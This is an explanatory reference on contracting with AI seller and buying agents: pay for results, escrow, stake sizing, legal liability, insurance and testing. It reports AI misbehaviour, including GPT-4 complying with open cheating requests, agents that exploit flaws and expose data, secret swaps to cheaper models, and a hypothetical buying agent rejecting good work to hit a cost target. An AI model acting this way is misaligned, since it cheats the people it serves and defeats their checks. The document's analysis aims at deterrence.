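A reputation record helps the company choose a seller, but a seller with a good record can still save $5 a job by switching to a cheaper model. The company can discourage this by tying payment to the result of a check on the translation, holding payment until someone accepts the work, or requiring a deposit that the seller loses if the translation fails the check.

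### Paying for results

Developers usually charge for their models by the token. A seller who bills the same way earns more when the model gives longer answers or "overthinks" an easy job. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* points out that the seller can also earn more by secretly running a cheaper model at the same price per token. A flat fee, such as $50 per translation, removes the incentive to waste tokens but not the incentive to use the cheaper model.

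That paper's remedy is to give the seller a share of the result's value, large enough to make the better model more profitable. Suppose each percentage point of accuracy on a set of mathematics problems is worth $1 to the buyer. The seller can run a small Llama model that reaches at most 50% accuracy or a larger one that reaches 82% and costs four times as much per token. The paper's formulas and measurements give these results.

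| Seller's share | Model the seller runs | Accuracy | Buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Small | 43% | $37 |
| 36% | Small | 47% | $30 |
| 37% | Large | 71% | $44 |

A buyer who raises the share from 14% to 36% gets slightly better work from the same small model and ends up $7 worse off. At 37%, the seller switches to the large model. A learning program playing the seller did not switch until 41%, so a sensible buyer would pay a little more than the formula gives. The threshold also depends on the models and their prices. On mathematics problems, it ranged from 26% to 73% across the model pairs that had one. These figures all assume that the buyer can measure accuracy for free and without error.

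Paying for results is more expensive when checks make mistakes. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) connects the best contract to the error rates of a statistical test. Suppose the company checks every translation, and the check fails 60% of those from the cheaper model and 2% of honest ones. If the seller gets a bonus only for passing, honest work raises its chance of getting the bonus from 40% to 98%, or by 58 percentage points. The bonus therefore has to be at least $5 / 0.58, or $8.62, to outweigh the $5 saved by using the cheaper model. The company can offer this without raising the price by making $8.62 of the existing $50 depend on passing.

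The buyer rarely knows exactly how much a seller can save by cheating, but Saig and colleagues show that an upper limit is enough to design a contract that works. In their tests, relying on a limit cost the buyer only slightly more than exact knowledge would have. If the company knew only that the saving was at most $8, it would make $13.79 depend on passing. When a language model graded conversational answers, the best scheme in which pay never fell as quality rose paid nothing for poor work, a standard amount for ordinary work and extra for exceptional work.

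Human reviews cost $6.67 each, too much for the company to review every translation. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a cheaper arrangement in which the buyer runs a simple check first and pays for a detailed one only when the first result makes it worthwhile. In the paper's example, the seller chooses among three older OpenAI models to answer general questions. The buyer pays $0.03 for any answer longer than 250 characters without checking it further. It sends shorter answers to a human reviewer and pays $0.47 if the reviewer prefers the answer to a reference answer. If a good answer is worth $2, the buyer gains $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract without a second check.

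Length was informative in this example because the cheapest model tended to write longer answers than the best one. The analysis does not account for a real seller defeating the rule by telling the cheap model to be brief. The translation company could run its free software checks first, since missing paragraphs and wrong numbers are harder to hide. It should still have a reviewer read a random sample of the translations that pass, because the software misses errors of meaning.

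### Holding the payment in escrow

A payment that depends on the result is useful only if the company can withhold it and the seller can trust the company to pay. Escrow is meant to meet both needs. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for setting up escrow on Ethereum. A purchase under it goes as follows.

1. The buyer creates a job with a description, an expiry time and an *evaluator*, the one account that can approve the work.
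2. The parties agree a price, and the buyer pays it into a program that holds the money.
3. The seller submits a reference to the finished work, such as its digital fingerprint, and delivers the translation itself by other means.
4. The evaluator approves or rejects the work. The program then pays the seller or refunds the buyer.
5. If the evaluator has done neither by the expiry time, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer.

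The buyer cannot take the money back while the job is under way, which protects a seller who has started work. But Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject anything, and the standard provides no way to appeal. A buyer can also name itself as evaluator, and could then reject a good translation, keep it and recover the $50. If the evaluator does nothing, the buyer gets a refund when the job expires, even if the seller has delivered.

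The evaluator's pay can also influence the decision. In the draft's sample code, any evaluator fee is a percentage of the price, paid only on approval. At 2%, an evaluator would earn $1 for approving a $50 translation and nothing for rejecting it. A flat fee paid for either decision would remove this bias, but not the pressure to please the buyer, who chooses the evaluator and may have more work to offer.

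The text of the standard requires the buyer to state the price it expects when it pays, and the payment must fail if the price has changed. The sample code also omits this check, so a seller could raise the price just before the buyer pays. A company that uses the code should add the check and limit how much the program can withdraw from its account.

In a public discussion of *ERC-8183*, a developer who had run a similar system since December 2025 said that most of the difficulty was in building a reliable evaluator for subjective work. Another developer, who offers evaluators made of several models, reported that three models agreed on 49 of 50 clear cases but split on 10 of 50 borderline ones. Agreement does not prove that the models were right, and disputes are more likely in borderline cases. Other participants objected that the standard is ordinary escrow with nothing specific to agents,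 and that a seller cannot correct and resubmit rejected work. A translation rejected for one wrong term would need a new job and a new payment.

One proposal in the *ERC-8183* discussion would select evaluators at random and require deposits that they lose for bad decisions. This would stop the buyer from choosing a friendly evaluator. But somebody still has to judge whether a decision was bad, and a majority vote would discourage experts from dissenting, as it does on panels of reviewers. For routine web pages, the company could act as its own evaluator, pay promptly and promise one free round of corrections. For expensive work, both sides should agree on an independent reviewer before the job starts.

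ERC-8183 holds the buyer's money but requires no deposit from the seller, so a seller who cheats on a job can lose only that job's $50 payment. If the company reviews 5% of jobs before releasing payment, cheating raises the seller's expected loss by 0.05 × 0.58 × $50 = $1.45, which is less than the $5 it saves. To deter cheating, the company would have to review just over 17% of jobs or have the seller put more than the payment at risk.

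### How large a stake has to be

Taking some or all of a seller's stake as a penalty is called *slashing*. The following calculation of the smallest effective stake is original to this reference. It uses four quantities:

- *D*, the amount a seller saves by cheating on one job
- *c*, the chance that the company audits a job
- *d*, the chance that a cheating seller's translation fails an audit
- *e*, the chance that an honest translation fails an audit

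Suppose the seller loses the whole stake *S* after a failed audit. An honest seller can expect to lose *ceS* per job, and a cheating seller *cdS*. Cheating therefore adds *cS*(*d* − *e*) to the expected loss and saves *D*. It doesn't pay if

*cS*(*d* − *e*) ≥ *D*, so the minimum stake is *S* = *D* / (*c*(*d* − *e*)).

Suppose cheating saves the seller $5, 5% of jobs are audited, and the audit failure rate is 60% for cheating and 2% for honest work. The minimum stake is then 5 / (0.05 × (0.60 − 0.02)), or about $172. If the seller also loses its $50 payment when a job fails the audit, a deposit of about $122 is enough.

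An honest seller also loses the stake on one job in 1,000, because 5% of jobs are audited and 2% of honest work fails the audit. The average loss to these false penalties is about $0.17 a job. If 20% of honest work failed the audit, the minimum stake would rise to $250 and the average loss to $2.50 a job, half of what the seller could save by cheating.

Substituting the minimum stake into *ceS* gives a general formula for this loss,

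*De* / (*d* − *e*).

The audit rate *c* cancels out. More frequent audits give an honest seller more chances to fail, but each failure costs proportionally less. The table shows this for the company's 1,000 monthly jobs.

| Share of jobs audited | Minimum stake | Monthly cost of reviews | Average false penalties per honest job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $862 | $67 | $0.17 |
| 5% | $172 | $333 | $0.17 |
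| 20% | $43 | $1,333 | $0.17 |
| 100% | $8.62 | $6,667 | $0.17 |

Only a more accurate check reduces the loss. If the check caught 90% of cheating instead of 60%, the average loss would fall to $0.11. If it failed 1% of honest work instead of 2%, the loss would fall to $0.08.

A stake of $8,620 with audits of one job in 1,000 would be impractical, although the table also seems to favor rare audits and an enormous stake. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues found the same problem with rewards. In their model, a buyer who can inspect at random always saves money by inspecting less often and promising a larger reward when it does, so no contract is optimal. They reject such contracts because the promised sums exceed any real budget and frighten off risk-averse sellers, and so large a stake would have the same faults.

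The company knows its failure rates only from tests, so it should leave a margin when setting the stake. In the earlier test of 300 jobs, the upper bound on the failure rate for honest work was 3.9%. If the true rate were that high and the check caught only half of the cheating, the minimum stake would be $217.

*Treating autonomous agents as untrusted participants*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, raises the question of whether this kind of analysis should allow for participants that are confidently wrong rather than dishonest. Here, the quantity *e* accounts for them. But if an honest operator cannot practically reduce its errors, a larger stake costs it more money without improving its translations.

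The formula also assumes that the company can take a full stake for each failed job. But a seller may deliver many jobs before the company finishes any audits, and the company can take a single stake only once. If a seller cheats on all 100 jobs in a batch, it saves $500 and has a 95% chance of failing at least one audit, compared with 10% for an honest seller. The stake must be at least $500 divided by the difference between those chances (0.857 before rounding), or $583. For 50 unchecked jobs the minimum is $341, and for 10 it is $198. A company that lets trusted sellers hold more unchecked orders should therefore require larger stakes from them.

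### Reducing false penalties

An honest seller who loses $172 because of one harsh reviewer may not come back. The company can ask for more evidence before it takes the money, either by having a second reviewer confirm every failure or by letting the seller appeal to an expert. The table assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently, that every seller appeals, and that the expert overturns 80% of wrong failures and 5% of correct ones.

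| Rule | Minimum stake | Average false penalties per honest job | The same, if 20% of honest work fails the first check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failed audit | $172 | $0.17 | $2.50 |
| A second reviewer must agree | $278 | $0.01 | $0.63 |
| The seller can appeal | $177 | $0.04 | $0.38 |

The second reviewer nearly eliminates false penalties when honest work rarely fails, but also lets more cheating through, so the stake has to rise. The appeal keeps the stake low because a good expert overturns few correct decisions. Both results get worse if reviewers share prejudices, such as a dislike of Brazilian usage in a Portuguese text. *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025) proposes human panels for contested penalties, but only as a concept. For the translation company, one expert whom both sides accept would be simpler. The company could charge a fee for appeals and refund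 it when the seller wins.

The company could also wait for several failures before taking the stake. Suppose it audits five of a seller's 100 monthly jobs and takes the stake only if at least two fail. An honest seller then has a 0.4% chance of losing it in any month, and a stake of $550 is enough to deter cheating on every job. But allowing one failure also makes small-scale cheating safer. With the $550 stake, a seller who cheats on one job in ten saves $50 a month and adds only about $26 to its expected penalty. The company would need a stake of about $1,040 to deter that as well.

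### Stakes that shrink after each penalty

The company could also take only part of the stake after each failure. If it takes 20%, the stake must be $862 to keep the first penalty at $172. An honest seller still loses about the same amount on average, but one unlucky failure no longer takes the whole stake.

However, the penalty shrinks with each failed audit. The second failure costs $138 and the third $110, while each act of cheating still saves $5. A seller who cheats on every job fails an audit about once in 33 jobs and saves about $167 between failures. Only the first penalty is larger than that, so cheating on every job becomes profitable after the first failure.

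Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, analyze this problem for services such as EigenAI and VeriLLM. They show that a stake can be large enough for a single job and still too small for a long relationship. If audits never make mistakes and the company takes a share *α* of the current stake after each failure, the initial stake has to be larger than the one-job minimum by a factor of at least

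1 + *δcα* / (1 − *δ*),

where *δ* is roughly the chance that the relationship survives another round, which they take to be a day. With audits of 1% of requests, penalties of 20% and a *δ* of 0.95, the stake needs to be 3.8% larger. Shang and colleagues put *δ* between 0.92 and 0.98. However, they also report that 0.5% to 1.5% of operators leave each day, which by their own formula gives a *δ* of about 0.985 to 0.995. At those values the stake has to be 13% to 40% larger.

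The paper also estimates that cheating would raise an operator's income by 1.5% to 8% at three existing services, assuming stakes that only just meet the one-job minimum. But it puts typical stakes at 1,000 or more times the payment for one request. With a 1% audit rate and a penalty of 20% of the stake, an operator who cheated on a request would lose at least two payments' worth of stake, on average, to save at most 40% of one payment. Stakes of that size also meet the stricter test, so the estimates do not show that the three services are insecure.

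Taking the whole stake after one failure solves the problem of shrinking penalties, and in simulations by Shang and colleagues it made every form of cheating a heavy loss. But one false alarm then costs an honest operator the whole stake. Shang and colleagues instead propose to keep penalties partial, audit more often after suspicious behaviour, take a larger share from operators with a bad record, and delay withdrawals so that nobody can cheat and leave with the deposit. In a deliberately difficult simulation, these measures cut the profit from the most effective forms of cheating by 31% to 54%.

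The translation company can use a simpler rule. After each penalty, the seller must restore the full deposit before it receives another order, so the next penalty is as large as the last. The company should also keep the deposit until it has finished auditing the seller's final jobs. A month would be enough for web pages, but mistakes in medicine labels can take much longer to surface.

### When a good reputation makes theft worthwhile

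A seller with a good record gets more work, so it has more to lose by cheating but also handles more money that it could steal. *Tempting the Agent* models this trade-off for agents that can abandon one identity and return under another.

The paper's illustrative values are easiest to follow in dollars. Suppose a highly rated seller holds $10,000 of customers' money. It can steal 70% of that, or $7,000. If it stays honest, it earns a 6% fee of $600, and starting again under a new name would cost it $500. Theft therefore leaves it $5,900 better off before any penalty. An honest seller also bears the cost of locking up its stake. If that cost is 1% of the stake per period, the stake must be at least $5,900 / 0.99, or $5,960, to make theft unprofitable within one period. If it is 5%, the minimum is $6,210. In general, the minimum stake as a share of the money entrusted to the seller is

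(*θ* − *f* − *k*) / (1 − *a*),

where *θ* is the share that the seller can steal, *f* is its fee, *k* is the cost of starting again as a share of the money entrusted, and *a* is the cost of locking up each dollar of stake.

The formula assumes that a thief always loses the stake. If the market caught only 60% of thieves and locking up money cost 1%, the same reasoning would require a stake of $10,000, equal to everything the seller holds. The formula also leaves out the cost of doing good work, so it somewhat overstates how attractive honesty is.

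The one-period formula also leaves out the future income that a thief gives up, a larger omission that works in the other direction. The full model includes this income, and its result depends on how much the seller values later income. Each extra dollar of business adds $0.70 to what the seller can steal. If the seller values next period's income at 90% of this period's, and its reputation changes slowly, the same dollar adds only $0.60 to the value of its present and future fees, so a better reputation makes theft more tempting. At 95%, the dollar adds $1.20 to the value of those fees, and a better reputation makes theft less tempting. These are assumed values, and the paper does not measure how real sellers behave.

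Escrow changes this calculation because the seller is not paid until somebody accepts the work. With 50 unchecked translations at $50 each, a seller paid in advance could take $2,500 and deliver nothing. Under escrow, the seller can gain only by cutting quality, which saves it $250. The $341 stake calculated earlier covers that saving, but it does not protect a confidential contract, which the seller could copy and sell.

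The model also gives a reason to demand no more than the minimum stake, since a larger one never increases effort among sellers who stay honest and may reduce it. The cost of locking up money makes extra business less profitable. Paying interest on deposits would reduce this effect.

### Small sellers, large losses and borrowed stakes

Requiring deposits favours sellers who already have money. Chaffer warns that systems based on deposited tokens can concentrate influence among the participants with the most resources. Borrowing a translation seller's $583 deposit at 10% a year costs about $5 a month, or five cents a job at 100 jobs a month. An established firm can easily afford that, but a newcomer who wants to work for ten buyers would need $5,830 in deposits before earning anything.

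The company can admit newcomers without a deposit if it checks more of their work. With payments in escrow and reviews of about 18% of jobs, the $50 payment is enough to deter cheating. Auditing at this rate instead of 5% costs about $0.87 more per job. The company could also withhold $5 from each payment until the seller has built up a deposit, then audit less often. The seller should get this money back if it leaves with a clean record.

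Stakes are a poor way to cover large harms. The company sets the deposit according to what a seller can save by cheating, which is usually far less than the damage a bad translation can do. A mistranslated dose on a medicine label might cost $1 million, and nobody will deposit that much to earn $200. A stake of a few hundred dollars can still discourage an operator from using a cheap model on the label, but the company needs another way to recover the loss.

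The penalty also falls on whoever deposited the money, who may not be the person who cheated. Shang and colleagues describe services that use *restaking*, in which cryptocurrency owners pledge their holdings to support services on the network. If investors provide 90% of a $172 stake, the operator has only about $17 of its own at risk. Cheating then saves the operator $5 a job and adds only $0.50 to its expected loss. The investors have a reason to supervise the operator, but they may know less about its translations than the company does. A running agent may not respond to the loss, so the company should require the operator to put up at least the minimum stake from its own money.

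## Assigning liability and buying insurance

If an agent mistranslates a dose and the error costs $1 million, a seller's deposit of a few hundred dollars won't cover the loss, and the agent owns nothing. Compensation has to come from the principal, the operator, the developer, the platform where the deal took place, or an insurer. If none of them owes it, the injured party bears the loss. Courts mostly decide such cases under law that is much older than language models.

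| Legal route | What the injured party has to prove | Who may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other side broke a promise | The party that made the promise |
| Agency | The principal authorised the act, or led others to believe that it had | The principal |
| Negligence | Carelessness caused foreseeable harm | Whoever was careless |
| Product liability | A defect caused harm, whether or not anyone was careless | The manufacturer |

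### Contracts that programs make

American law has accepted contracts between programs since the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. Section 14 lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a contract is not invalid just because a program made it, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

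UETA's official comments treat a program as a tool and hold whoever uses it responsible for the results. They leave courts to adapt this definition when programs can learn and act autonomously. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, also says that a program cannot be a legal agent, only an instrument of its user. The translation company would therefore struggle to disown an order by saying that its buying agent exceeded its spending limit. It would do better to argue that the seller could see the limit and had no reason to think the order was valid.

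A mistake can sometimes undo a contract if the other side knew about it, but a program does not know things as a person does. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange that had led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract with the trader who had profited. The majority judged whether that trader had known of the mistake by what the programmer knew, because the programs were deterministic and did only what they had been programmed to do. That reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, because its operator may be unable to predict how it will respond to an unusual offer.

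### Negligence and the defence that the AI did it

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline liable for its chatbot's inaccurate information about bereavement fares. Jake Moffatt booked flights in November 2022 after the chatbot said that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

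The Moffatt decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information, whereas an agent can spend money. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chat. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but did not produce them, and the tribunal rejected that defence. The airline also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. A company that buys an agent could lose in the same way if it cannot produce the agent's logs.

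California has now banned a version of Air Canada's argument. Under *California Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added the section, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. An injured person still has to prove negligence or another ground for the claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. For example, a translation seller could not argue that its model decided by itself to leave out a warning, but it could argue that the buyer had told the model to shorten the text.

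Negligence is also a poor way to recover purely financial losses between businesses, because American courts generally leave those to contract law. Many courts make an exception for negligent misrepresentation, which was the claim in *Moffatt*.

### Product liability in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) makes it easier for injured people to claim for harm from software. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and the injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one once the claimant shows it is likely. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduced through an update. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

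Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. The translation company therefore could not use it to recover the price of bad work. A patient who took a wrong dose because of a mistranslated label could use it against the medicine's manufacturer, because courts consider labelling when deciding whether a product is defective. The manufacturer would then have to recover the money from its translation seller, usually under their contract. US courts still disagree about when software counts as a product.

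### Entering a website against its owner's wishes

A buying agent may also cause trouble for a platform that never agreed to deal with it. Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law, alleging that the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser broke both rules. An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to favour Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let a platform revoke another company's access even though users had given that company their passwords, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

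A judge barred the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from customers' Amazon accounts on 9 March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. Comet runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the browser contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. It also held that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) concerns access by a person, so the assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon, however advanced it was.

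The ruling protects a company that supplies an agent built like Comet, but a court could rule differently on an agent that runs on the supplier's own servers and contacts websites directly. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the Software & Information Industry Association complained that the decision left "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for its actions. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

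The court did not decide whether Perplexity was liable on other grounds, such as contract or tort. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The translation company has more reason to worry about this notice than about the hacking law, because Amazon is treating the customer as the party that made the promise. If the company's buying agent uses a marketplace that bans agents, the company could lose its account or face a claim for breach of contract.

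### Guidance and voluntary promises

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which gives more specific advice than most legislation. It recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make named people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and tell users what they are responsible for. Compliance is voluntary, and organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do, but a court might treat such guidance as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

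In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement of 3 December that Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These commitments are voluntary too, and give the translation company no right to compensation. They cover large AI companies, not the strangers who run seller agents. If the translation company wants an audit it can rely on, it needs a contract that entitles it to see the results and to leave if the seller fails.

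### Who pays for $20,000 of unwanted work

Suppose the company rents its buying agent from a vendor for $500 a month. The agent malfunctions and orders 400 translations of web pages that another seller translated last year. At $50 each, they cost $20,000. The new seller has done nothing wrong, since every order carried a valid credential and it had never seen the pages. By the time an employee cancels the orders, the seller has delivered 300 translations and has not started the other 100.

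The company owes $15,000 for the finished work, even though it has no use for it. Its contract lets it cancel unstarted jobs for 10% of their price, which adds $500. Without that clause, the seller could claim its lost profit on those jobs.

The company can then try to recover some of the $15,500 from the vendor, which had promised to enforce a spending cap of $3,000 a day. The logs show that an update disabled the cap that morning. The company would have spent $3,000 even with a working cap, so the vendor's failure caused $12,500 of the loss. But the vendor's contract limits its liability to 12 months' fees, or $6,000, so the company bears the remaining $9,500.

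| Contract term | Record that settles it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The seller may rely on a valid credential | The credential and the limits it showed | The company cannot disown the orders |
| The buyer can cancel unstarted jobs for 10% | The time of the cancellation and of the start of each job | The bill falls from $20,000 to $15,500 |
| The vendor enforces a $3,000 daily cap | A log of versions and settings | The vendor is responsible for $12,500 |
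| The vendor's liability stops at 12 months' fees | The vendor's invoices | The vendor pays only $6,000 |

Small changes to the facts would change how the loss is divided. If an employee had set the cap too high, the company would bear the whole $15,500. If the vendor had accepted liability of up to $25,000, the company would bear only $3,000. The model's developer probably owes nothing in any of these versions, because the cap was ordinary code that the vendor wrote.

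The company could also ask sellers to hold any orders above 60 a day until a person confirms them. Under section 10 of UETA, if both sides agree on a procedure for catching errors and one of them skips it, the other can escape an order that the procedure would have caught. The section concerns errors in transmission, and a court might not apply it to an agent's bad decision, so the contract should state that the company does not have to pay for unconfirmed orders above the limit. A seller that ignored this term would be paid $3,000 and absorb the rest. Sellers may refuse the term or charge more for accepting the risk.

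### Insurance when nobody attacked

An insurer might cover the $9,500, but probably not under a standard cyber policy. Most such policies are written for security events, such as a break-in or an employee stealing data, whereas the buying agent used access that the company had deliberately given it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report from August, gives a larger example, in which a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one, moves through the systems and exposes sensitive data, so the company has a serious loss that no conventional hacker caused. PocketOS's deleted database raises the same difficulty.

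Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI rather than excluding AI. QBE, for example, will still pay when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. But insurers are discussing exclusions for losses that a single model causes at many organisations at once. Some may also decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event.

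Other types of policy have changed more. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a standard form from January 2026 lets insurers exclude from general liability policies any injuries, property damage and advertising claims caused by generative AI. A policy with this exclusion might not cover harm to a patient from a mistranslated label. Between January 2025 and January 2026, professional liability insurers also moved from policies that do not mention AI to ones that either cover it on stated conditions or exclude it completely.

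More than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may still come from policies that neither include nor exclude AI, according to a study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that Rosanes describes. The firm certifies and insures agents, so it benefits if customers worry about their existing cover. Even so, the translation company shouldn't assume that a policy that doesn't mention AI will cover its claims. It should ask the insurer in writing about an unwanted order, a leaked contract and an injured patient, because each might fall under a different policy. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for specific AI risks, such as a model that performs worse than promised or gives false answers.

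Underwriters now ask applicants for records of how they govern AI, including their tests and which steps need a person's approval. In Zorz's interview *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), the insurance lawyer David Halbreich warns that an insurer can treat these answers as binding promises and use them to deny a claim. If a company writes that a pharmacist approves every medicine label, one unapproved label could put its cover at risk. The company should describe what its staff actually do, including the exceptions.

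Professional liability policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, and may exclude mistakes from before a stated date. If a labeling error from 2026 didn't injure anyone until 2028, the company would need a policy in 2028 that still covered work from 2026.

### Why one update is hard to price

Insurers have little history of claims involving agents, and the losses are unusually likely to hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in any year. It can expect ten claims a year, totaling $1 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 21 claims is less than one in 1,000, so $2.1 million will nearly always be enough to cover a year's claims.

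Now suppose all the firms use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a bad update causes the loss at all of them. The average cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. If keeping money in reserve costs 5% a year, the insurer has to charge each firm about $5,950 a year, compared with $1,055 when the losses are independent. Even if shared updates cause only a tenth of the risk, one year in 1,000 will bring 1,000 claims.

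Insuring more customers does not solve the problem if they all use the same model. Ten years of claims from 1,000 firms would provide 10,000 firm-years of data on ordinary mistakes, but would cover perhaps only a few dozen major model updates. An insurer can limit its losses by capping the total it pays for one event, but this leaves customers with less protection when they most need it. It could also offer a discount to firms that first try each update on a small share of their work, since a fault would then show up before it affected every order.

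### Strict liability

A negligence rule can leave a patient with no compensation, because an outsider may be unable to show what the operator should have done differently. *Strict liability* would make the operator pay for the harm even if it had been careful. It also changes prices. Suppose careful sellers still make one $1 million mistake in every 10,000 medicine labels, an average of $100 a label. A seller can charge $200 under negligence, leaving that cost with patients, but has to charge about $300 under strict liability. The buyer may then find a human specialist cheaper.

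Opponents of strict liability argue that an operator would pay for faults in a model it cannot inspect or repair, and that small sellers might be unable to afford insurance. Strict liability also achieves nothing if the operator has no money. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed to address this by combining strict liability for operators of high-risk AI with compulsory insurance, with liability for deaths and injuries limited to €2 million. The European Commission instead made a milder proposal in 2022, which kept negligence as the basis for liability but made it easier to prove. It withdrew that proposal in 2025. The EU's no-fault rule therefore covers manufacturers of defective products, but not everyone who operates an agent.

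The argument for strict liability is strongest when an agent injures strangers, who had no chance to negotiate, and much weaker for $50 orders between businesses, which can decide in a contract who bears the loss.

### Legal personality for agents

Some proposals would instead let people sue the agent itself. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" that pay for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter the next year, and in a 2020 proposal the Parliament called legal personality unnecessary. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

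Arbel and colleagues propose a more practical version, the A-corp, which is a company that humans own and AI systems run. An injured party could sue one registered defendant with its own property, even if the people behind a long chain of agents could not be traced. But a company usually protects its owners from its debts. If an A-corp held $1,000 and caused $1 million of harm, the victim would recover a tenth of a percent and the owners would lose only what they had invested. An operator who is personally liable today might set up an A-corp to limit that liability.

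The law could require every A-corp to hold enough capital or insurance to pay for likely harms. That would help victims, but lawmakers could require the same of operators without creating a new kind of legal person. The argument for A-corps is therefore strongest when no operator can be found. The translation company can avoid most of those situations by buying medical work only from sellers that provide a verified legal name and a current certificate of insurance.

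## Testing for failures when agents act for others

Courts and insurers can compensate the translation company only after it has lost money. Finding faults before the buying agent spends anything is cheaper, but testing each part separately will miss some. Even if a seller's agent passes a quality test and the payment program refuses every order above its limit, the arrangement can fail once the agents work for people who want different things. The company wants accurate translations at a low price, each seller wants more income, and the employee who instructs the buying agent may mainly want to meet a savings target. Researchers have observed six failures of this kind, mostly in simulations.

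### Vague goals that invite cheating

People are more willing to cheat through an agent if they don't have to ask it to cheat. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, published in *Nature* in September 2025. Participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some reported it themselves, while others delegated the report to a program.

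| How the participant reported the roll | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing exact rules for a program | About 75% |
| By choosing the examples that trained a program | About half |
| By setting a program's goal, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12% to 16% |

Participants who wrote rules had to specify each false number, while those who set a goal only had to move a dial towards profit.

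The experiments also compared how people and language models responded to instructions. When a written instruction openly asked for maximum cheating on the die roll, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and human agents 42%. In a tax game, the figures were 61% and 26%. Newer models may refuse more often, but that would not help when the user gives a vague goal, because it contains no explicit request to cheat. Of the safeguards the researchers tried, a sentence from the user forbidding cheating on that specific task reduced cheating the most but did not eliminate it.

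Suppose an employee tells the buying agent to cut translation costs by 10%. The agent could reject good translations, recover the payments and publish the texts anyway. Saving $5,000 this way would take 100 rejections a month, five times as many as there would be if the agent rejected only bad translations. The company can check for this by comparing rejected translations with the text on its website, and the log should record who set the goal. The company should also give the agent exact grounds for rejection, forbid it to use work it has rejected, and have a second employee approve any change to its goal.

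### Breaking rules to reach a target

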